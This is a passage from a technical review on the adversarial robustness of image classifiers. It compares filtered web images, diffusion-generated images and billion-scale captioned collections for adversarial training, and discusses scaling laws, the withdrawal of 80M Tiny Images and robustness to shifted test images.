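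The problem follows directly from how the images were collected, since the procedure never required anyone to look at the words or the pictures. WordNet lists insults because it covers English nouns in general. Listing an insult doesn't apply it to anyone, but 80M-TI attached insults to photographs of particular people. About 23% of its images, some 18 million, show people, and Prabhu and Birhane count none of these as consensual.

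Torralba told The Register that the lab had not known about the offensive material and should have screened it by hand. According to the official statement, however, the images are too numerous and too small for manual inspection to be reliable. These can both be true, because someone could have read the 75,000 words in a few days and caught the slurs, but nobody can check 79 million thumbnails. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes that even a small number of bad images can cancel the advantage of such a large collection. ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet, and its curators later proposed removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, according to *Multimodal datasets* (2021).

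Without the full collection, researchers cannot try a new filter, move the cutoff or draw new random images, so they cannot repeat the experiment that mixed filtered images with random ones. The 500,000 images selected by Carmon and colleagues remained available for download, and Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues used them in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the year after the withdrawal. This extract has no search words attached, and CIFAR-10 has no class for people, so it probably contains few of the offensive images, although the filter was not designed to remove them. It is unclear whether the request to delete copies covers extracts such as this one and CIFAR-10, which is still a standard benchmark.

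### A generator instead of a web collection

Gowal and colleagues proposed generated images in 2021, partly so that others could avoid 80M-TI. They kept the steps of robust self-training but took the extra images from a generative model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They sampled 100,000 images per class.

The best generator tested was DDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

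Rebuffi and colleagues, from the same group, used the same method to train some networks with web images and others with generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, later replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks, for two sizes of Wide ResNet.

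| Extra images | 36 million weights | 267 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| 500,000 filtered web images | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 100 million from DDPM, longer training | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| 50 million from EDM, longer training | 67.17% | 70.69% |

A million DDPM images gave about three quarters of the gain in robust accuracy that 500,000 web images gave. They also raised clean accuracy much less. In the smaller network, it rose from 84.3% to 86.0% with generated images and to 89.4% with web images. Gowal and colleagues needed 200 times as many generated images as web images, and two and a half times as many epochs, to match the robust accuracy from web images. They did not exceed it, because Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.56% with the larger network by combining web images with CutMix.

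With 500,000 images generated by EDM, the smaller network of Wang and colleagues reached 62.76%, almost the same as the network trained with 500,000 web images. Both networks trained for about 39,000 steps, and extra images made up 70% of each batch. The setups weren't identical, since Wang and colleagues used half as many images per step but also softened the labels slightly. Softening the labels added about half a point in a separate test.

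On CIFAR-100, the larger network reached 42.67% with 50 million EDM images. The best earlier result with web images, from a network of the same size, was 36.88%.

### When generated images help

Gowal and colleagues asked when a network trained only on generated images would be as robust as one trained on unlimited real ones. If the network's capacity is limited, it is enough that the labeling classifier is right on every realistic image and that the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones.

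If a network has unlimited capacity, the generated images do not have to follow the same distribution as real images, though the labeler must still be accurate. The generator must have some chance of producing an image near each realistic one, and it must never produce an image that is within an attack's reach of a realistic one but gets a different label. Useless images do no harm because such a network can fit all of its training data.

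A web image of a teapot labeled "ship" does not violate these conditions, because no permitted change turns a realistic picture of a cat or a truck into a teapot. Consistently mislabeled teapots ruin the classifier in the Gaussian model, but that classifier is linear and has very little capacity. Out-of-class images should therefore do less harm in larger networks.

Gowal and colleagues used images from BigGAN, an older generator, in place of real photographs. Only 1% of the training images came from BigGAN, and the other 99% were blurry samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each CIFAR-10 class. When the BigGAN images included all ten classes, the network with 267 million weights was 17.4 points more robust than one with about 11 million. This is indirect evidence that a large network might tolerate random web images better than the small one Carmon and colleagues tested. But the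 blurry samples still have the typical colors and layout of their class, while an unrelated web image, such as a photo of a teapot, does not.

The blurry samples also helped a little on real test images, raising robust accuracy by 0.9 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. Accurate labels mattered less than the theory might suggest. With a labeler that was right only 74.5% of the time, DDPM images still raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 58.2%. This gain was more than half of what they gave with a 95.7% accurate labeler.

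### How robustness carries over from a proxy

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, treat generated images as samples from a proxy distribution, one that stands in for the real distribution. They measure the robustness of a classifier h by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies. If D is the real distribution and D̃ the proxy, and every class is equally common in both, then

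$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the average, over classes, of the smallest mean distance achievable by pairing the real images of a class with proxy images of the same class.

The bound holds for every classifier and follows from the triangle inequality. If two partners are a distance r apart, any misclassified point is at most r farther from one than from the other. Their distances to the nearest error therefore differ by at most r, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

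The same framework applies to web images. A teapot labeled "ship" must be paired with a real ship, and the two images are far apart, so the bound gets looser as the share of out-of-class images grows. Robustness may still carry over when the bound is loose, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The distance is hard to estimate from samples, because even two sets of real photographs contain few close pairs. Sehwag and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both. If the two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make their images indistinguishable. Their measure, ARC, adds up the best discriminator's advantage over guessing for attacks of every size ε:

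$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon$$

Racc* is the highest accuracy that any discriminator can reach under attack. Without an attack, even a small discriminator recognized every generator's images almost perfectly, so its accuracy cannot be used to rank the generators.

To test ARC, they trained a separate small network for each of seven generators, using a million generated images and no real ones, and measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared ARC with FID, the usual measure of image quality, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features on real and generated images. Lower values are better for both measures.

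| Generator | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks all seven generative models correctly, while FID ranks StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last. The same network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real training images, less than it reached with the DDPM images.

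The evidence for ARC is this ranking rather than the theory. Sehwag and colleagues prove that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. A high ARC therefore shows the proxy is far from the real distribution, but a low ARC does not guarantee that the proxy is close.

The discriminator can also score individual images. Selecting the generated images that were hardest for it to distinguish from real ones improved robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by an average of 0.5 points over random selection. The same score could rank web images, and unlike a classifier's confidence, it would take attacks into account.

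Sehwag and colleagues also compared generated and web images for certified robustness, using the same network design as Carmon and colleagues. Ten million DDPM images gave 66.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 63.8% for the 500,000 web images.

### Quantity and quality

With a generator, a trainer can vary the number of images without changing their source, which was impossible with 80M-TI. Wang and colleagues did this with the smaller network and a fixed training length of 400 epochs:

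| EDM images | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and a hundred times as many add less than two points. The web experiments of 2020 leveled off at the same number. A network of this size, trained for a fixed time, seems unable to use many more images of any kind, so the plateau doesn't have to mean that the additional web images were bad. However, going from 500,000 to a million images raised the result by 0.6 points with generated images, while with web images it fell by 0.2 points. The falling relevance of the web images may explain this difference.

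Longer training makes larger sets more useful. With 20 million EDM images, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400, but with 500,000 web images, 800 epochs had given a worse result than 400.

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of steps EDM takes to remove noise. A million images made in 5 steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy. With 10 steps, FID fell to 2.5 and robust accuracy rose to 62.8%. With 20 steps, FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%. FID is therefore a fair guide to robustness within a single generator, although it failed to rank different generators. Even the crude 5-step images were much better than no generated images.

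Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, turned such observations into a formula. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of different quality. If N is the number of weights, D the number of images and F their FID, one of their formulas for the loss on attacked test images can be written as

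$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{\varepsilon}$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The last term shrinks only if the images get better, so imperfect images set a limit on the loss that adding more of them cannot remove. The Gaussian model predicts the same kind of limit for web images with a shifted style. In the fit, the limit is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and would be 0.48 for perfect ones.

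Image quality also affects how a trainer should use additional computing power. With good images, the best network size and the best number of images grow at about the same rate as computation increases. With the 5-step images, the best network size grows much faster than the best number of images, roughly as the 0.73 power of computation versus the 0.27 power. If web images behave the same way, a trainer with a poorly matched collection should enlarge the network before collecting more images.

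Bartoldson and colleagues used these formulas to reach a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Their network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, more than Wang and colleagues' much larger network reached with the same amount of computation.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. One reason is that some attacked images no longer show their original class. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. Without these images, the network would score 79.49%. Three people is a tiny sample, but the finding suggests that the usual scores understate how close networks are to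 human performance.

### New information and copies

A generator trained on 50,000 images has no information about frogs beyond what those images contain. In the Gaussian model, generated images would therefore be useless, because they would scatter around the mean estimated from the labeled images, and averaging any number of them would only return that estimate. Real unlabeled images scatter around the true mean, so averaging them improves the estimate.

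On CIFAR-10, generated images nevertheless gave at least as much robustness as web images. Adversarial training on the 50,000 training images alone must therefore leave much of their information unused, so the shortage of images is partly a failure to learn from the ones available. Web images add new examples, but some of the robustness gained from them may come from keeping the network from memorizing the original images.

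Information from outside the training set matters more when there are few images per class. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, which contains images from 200 ImageNet classes. Robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4% with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.3% with images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The second generator's training data may have included some of the test images, if those came from ImageNet's training set. Someone with a small set of labeled images may therefore still need outside images to train either the classifier or the generator.

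In other respects, generated images avoid the weaknesses of web images. A generator can supply as many images of frogs as of dogs, and nearly all of its images show one of the classes. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to pick the best fifth of 5 million generated images for their set of a million, but they left their larger sets unfiltered and got better results with them. A generator that was not trained on the test images cannot copy them, although it can reproduce the near-duplicates of them in CIFAR-10's training set.

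A generative model can copy its training images, and the copies would take up room in the extra data without adding anything new. Gowal and colleagues checked for this by comparing 10,000 DDPM images with equal numbers of training and test images. By one measure of similarity, 29.3% of the generated images had their nearest neighbor among the training images and 29.2% among the test images, which suggests hardly any copying. By another measure the shares were 31.2% and 26.4%, so some images seem to lie too close to the training set. The comparison included only a fifth of the training images, so it could have missed copies of the rest. *MGE* (2026) presents an attack that steers diffusion models toward reproducing their training images, and tests it on models trained on CIFAR-10. The attack shows a privacy risk, but not how often copies appear in ordinary samples.

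Rebuffi and colleagues used the second measure to make the same comparison for the filtered web images. The shares were 30.1% and 29.2%, close to the ideal of one third each. Their DDPM images more often had other generated images as nearest neighbors, so the web images were more varied than the same number of generated images from 2021.

Since the two sources have different strengths, combining them might work better than using either alone, but the main experiments in these papers never mix them. Conventions in the field may discourage mixing, because RobustBench marks networks trained with extra data, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, describe leaving out all additional data as a conventional condition for a fair comparison. A simple test would be to train one network on 500,000 EDM images, another on the 500,000 web images and a third on half of each. If the third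 network did best, the web images would be contributing something that the generator could not learn from CIFAR-10 alone.

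## Training on billion-image web collections

In 2024, adversarial training on more than a billion web images raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 71.0%. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, the gains from filtered web images had leveled off at about 500,000 images, and random web images had been nearly useless. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was still rising at 1.3 billion images, so the CIFAR-10 gains probably leveled off because the earlier experiments used small networks and short training. The new results are weaker evidence on whether irrelevant images help, because filters had already removed many images from the web collections and every remaining image had a caption.

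### Captions in place of pseudo-labels

Wang, Li and colleagues set the record with AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their web images came from LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, a newer collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images.

In robust self-training, a classifier would have to assign one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to each of these images. AdvXL uses the captions instead. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that an image and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues took a text network of this kind, froze it, and trained a new image network to match it. Let h_i be the image network's output for image i and t_j the text network's output for caption j, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of n pairs, half of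 the loss on image i is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(h_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a learned constant. This is the usual classification loss with the n captions in the place of classes. The other half asks for the right image given a caption. The attack changes only the image, not the caption.

Training on captions should mostly remove the harm from meaningless labels, except where the caption itself is wrong. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign a teapot to one of its ten classes, such as ship or truck, but a caption that mentions the teapot is a correct target.

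However, captions are a form of supervision. People wrote them, though not for this purpose, and the frozen text network had learned from captioned images. Every AdvXL network also trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled images. AdvXL therefore shows that web images can work without class labels of their own, but it does not show that they can work without captions.

### A cheap first stage

Full adversarial training on billions of images would take an enormous amount of compute, so AdvXL splits training into two stages. The first, much longer stage reduces compute by using images only 112 pixels wide and a one-step attack. The short second stage uses images 224 pixels wide and a three-step attack.

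Wang, Li and colleagues tested this design on ImageNet alone with ViT-B, a network of about 87 million weights. They measured robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. (All ℓ∞ results on ImageNet below use a limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.)

| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size images, one attack step | yes | 75.5% | 54.5% |
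| Small images, one attack step | yes | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Small images, three attack steps | yes | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Small images, one attack step | no | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. A stronger attack in the first stage did not help. The second stage was essential, and using the same computation for a longer first stage instead gave much worse results.

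In the runs with web images, the second stage processed 38.4 million images, exactly 30 passes over ImageNet, so this stage probably used the labeled images. If so, AdvXL is closer to pre-training than to robust self-training, where every batch contains both web and labeled images. It would also mean that most of the web images were used only with a weak attack at low resolution.

### Results under AutoAttack

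The table compares the two largest AdvXL networks with the best earlier ones. The ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the changes to all pixel values.

| Network | Web images | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | none | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | none | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
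| ViT-g (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

All four networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but the AdvXL networks lead by more under the other two attack types than under ℓ∞. Their advantage is therefore not specific to the type of attack used in training.

The lead is only partly due to the web images. ViT-g has a billion weights, five times as many as Swin-L, and its training took about 12 times as much computation as Swin-L's. Without the lower-compute first stage, it would have taken about 250 times as much.

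### Data, model size and training length

Some of the smaller runs change one factor at a time. They use ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million labeled images in 19,000 classes and includes ImageNet. Robust accuracy is again measured against 20-step PGD.

| Network | Images besides ImageNet | Images processed in first stage | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
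| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the network and the training length fixed, ten times as many different images added 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Tripling the length then added 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K, so the larger network needed more images to be of any use. (The second of these comparisons is slightly unfair, because ViT-H used even smaller images and one more attack step in its first stage.)

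The web runs are harder to interpret. Replacing ImageNet-21K with LAION-400M added 3.9 points for the same network, but the first stage was also 3.2 times as long. If every doubling of length adds about 1.4 points, as it did on ImageNet-21K, length accounts for 2.3 of those points and the new images for 1.6. Moving from LAION-400M to DataComp-1B added 6.0 points, but this step also used a larger network and twice the length. The same arithmetic leaves about 2.4 points for the change of collection. These estimates are rough, and if longer training brings diminishing returns, the images account for more of the gain.

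Replacing 13 million hand-labeled images with 400 million captioned web images did no visible harm. This is a much better result for web images than the CIFAR-10 results would suggest.

The effects of training length and the number of images are also hard to separate. The first stage made 200 passes over ImageNet but only about four over DataComp-1B. The scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues on generated CIFAR-10 images have the same problem, because their networks saw each image only once, so more images always meant longer training.

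Small-scale findings may not hold for large collections. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt network was 1.7 points more robust than a vision transformer of similar size, but with LAION-400M and larger versions of both, the transformer was more robust by 3.7 points.

### Filtered and unfiltered collections

Both web collections were filtered. LAION-400M was filtered with CLIP to remove images that did not match their captions, and was also screened for sexual content. Wang, Li and colleagues still describe it as relatively non-curated. DataComp-1B was filtered more strictly, keeping about 1.3 billion of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, or one in ten.

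The CLIP filter is still far looser than the filter of Carmon and colleagues, which kept fewer than one image in a hundred. It also checks only whether a caption describes its image, so it removes badly labeled images but can keep images that show none of the task's classes.

How much the filtering of DataComp-1B contributes to robust accuracy at this scale is unknown. A direct test would adversarially train the same network for the same time on DataComp-1B and on an equally large random sample of the 12.8 billion images it was filtered from, but no such run has been found. The AdvXL results with LAION-400M and DataComp-1B cannot isolate the effect of filtering, because the two runs also differ in network size and training length.

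### Adversarially trained vision-language models

Some of the researchers behind AdvXL, which used ImageNet's labels, later trained a model without them. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP from scratch on DataComp-1B, replacing half of the original web captions with machine-written descriptions. ΔCLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes.

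ΔCLIP reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the best networks trained on ImageNet's labeled images before AdvXL. The comparison is approximate because the test used 1,000 images and only two AutoAttack-type attacks. But with enough computation, captioned web images alone can apparently replace a million hand-labeled ones. Training processed more than 5.7 billion images and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

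Earlier robust CLIP models were adversarially fine-tuned from an existing model on ImageNet, which takes less compute. The table compares ΔCLIP with TeCoA, the stronger of these models on ImageNet. Four of the other test sets are variants of ImageNet. V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way, A contains images that ordinary networks tend to get wrong, R contains paintings, sketches and other artwork, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

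| Test images | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.1% | 30.6% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.8% | 3.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 41.9% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 39.6% | 13.1% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 29.7% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 22.5% | 6.5% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

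Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to it. That fits the figures, because the two models are equally accurate on unaltered ImageNet images but differ widely on most other measures. However, ΔCLIP is also a larger network, takes larger images as input and had far more adversarial training, so the variety of the web images may not be the only reason for the gap. Satellite photographs are an exception, as the model had almost no robustness on them even after training on a billion web images, so this training may not work well for specialized tasks.

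The robustness carries over to models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image network to a language model, answered 71.5% of questions correctly on one benchmark, but only 0.3% when the images were attacked at 4/255. With ΔCLIP as its image network, it scored 74.8% on unaltered images and 59.6% on attacked ones. Further adversarial training of the combined model raised its score at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered its score on unaltered images by about five points. The same training failed completely when the model started from an ordinary CLIP network, so robust pre-training seems to be necessary.

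Few groups have the computing power for such runs. *Double Visual Defense* estimates that adversarial training adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP's text network, leaves out the largest image networks for lack of computing power.

### A comparison of 36 existing models

Researchers can study scale with less compute by comparing existing models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks change colors, lay patterns of circles or polygons over images, move objects to new backgrounds, or add noise and blur. They also count artwork as an attack. The attack success rate is the share of images that a model classifies correctly before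 the change but incorrectly after it.

These attacks do not target a particular model's weak points, and nearly all the models had ordinary rather than adversarial training. The results are therefore not robust accuracies in the sense used for CIFAR-10. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's original CLIP model, trained on 400 million web images, classified 76.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but none under a 4/255 attack.

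For these milder attacks, ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But models with more training images also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

$$\text{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights}) + 137.67$$

The simple fit predicts a 13.5-point improvement from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the joint fit predicts only 2.0 points.

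The joint fit may overcorrect. The study includes two CLIP models of the same design, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images from the MetaCLIP collection. The larger set lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. A regression on only 36 models from many different families can hardly separate the two factors precisely.

The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, with a success rate of 10.3%. It learned without labels from 142 million images that Zimmerli and colleagues describe as highly curated. SigLIP models of similar size needed about 155 times as many web images to approach its robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that curation matters more than quantity, but DINOv2 and SigLIP also differ in training method, and no two models in the study differ only in curation.

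They also fitted separate lines for web-crawled collections and others. The slopes were almost the same, but at any given size the models trained on web-crawled images were about 6.6 points more vulnerable. By this estimate, a web collection has to be about 30 times larger to give the same robustness. That figure is doubtful because it depends on extending the lines far beyond the data. ImageNet's two versions have 1.2 and 14 million images, while the captioned web collections start at 400 million. Many of the ImageNet models had also trained on ImageNet's own classes, which gave them an advantage in a test on ImageNet.

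The best evidence on filtering comes from four CLIP models of about the same size. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training collection | Images | All attacks | Changed hue | Heavy circular mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, small version | 400 million | 27.1% | 16.1% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full version | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 14.5% | 77.3% |
| DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0% | 10.8% | 87.7% |
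| LAION-2B and COYO-700M | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 69.8% |

The model trained on the quality-filtered set was robust to color changes but did worst when a mask hid much of the picture. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed images of partly hidden objects. Selecting images by confidence, as was done for CIFAR-10, risks removing such images too. The model trained on two combined collections did best overall, but it belongs to a different model family (EVA02), so its data may not fully explain the result.

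### Robustness on shifted test images

Uncurated images come in many styles, so training on them could make a network robust on test images that differ from the benchmark's own. The standard tests cannot detect this kind of robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured it in *OODRobustBench* for 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained. They attacked new photographs of the same classes, artwork, and images with noise, blur or fog. AutoAttack was too slow for so many tests, so they used a faster attack whose results differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

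Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 27 points on shifted ImageNet images. The best ImageNet network's robust accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 23.6%. For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images was close to a linear function of robust accuracy on the original test set. If this trend continued, a network with perfect robustness on ImageNet would reach only 43% on the shifted images. For fog, a ten-point gain on the original test set came with a gain of only about one point on the shifted images.

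To see whether extra images help, Li and colleagues compared networks of one design that Gowal and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10:

| Extra images | Original test images | Shifted test images | Original images, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | 29.4% |
| Generated | 66.2% | 42.8% | 33.7% |
| Filtered web images | 66.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% |

About three quarters of the gain carried over to shifted images, which is almost exactly what the linear trend predicts. Web images were no better than generated ones, although they should have had an advantage because two of the shifted test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, also came from 80M-TI. A filter that selects images for their resemblance to CIFAR-10 may remove the variety that would help with other styles.

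Training on the much larger and more loosely filtered DataComp-1B produced a different result. ΔCLIP's lead over TeCoA was 17.5 points on ImageNet but averaged 26.7 points on ImageNet-V2, A, R and ObjectNet. Its average robust accuracy on these four sets was 48.9%, above the 43% ceiling. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the ceiling also covers noise, blur and fog, on which Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test ΔCLIP. But ΔCLIP's lead grew on shifted images, whereas under the usual trend it would have shrunk.

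One likely reason is that these images differ little from what a network trained on the web has already seen, since paintings, sketches and odd camera angles are common there. The 36-model study found a similar pattern without adversarial training. Models trained on more images were much better at recognizing artwork but only moderately better at handling noise and blur. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to how rarely such damage appears in training images.

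Variety may also affect which features a network relies on. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyze a two-class model with one feature that always matches the class and another, such as the background, that usually does. If the background matches the class only moderately often, training on ℓ∞ perturbations makes the classifier rely on it less and raises accuracy on a balanced test set. If the match is very strong, perturbations help only when the true feature is easier to learn than the background; otherwise they can make the problem worse. A web collection that shows cows on beaches as well as in meadows would weaken the match. The analysis covers only clean accuracy and its experiments use artificial data, so it suggests a possible mechanism for ΔCLIP's results but does not test it.
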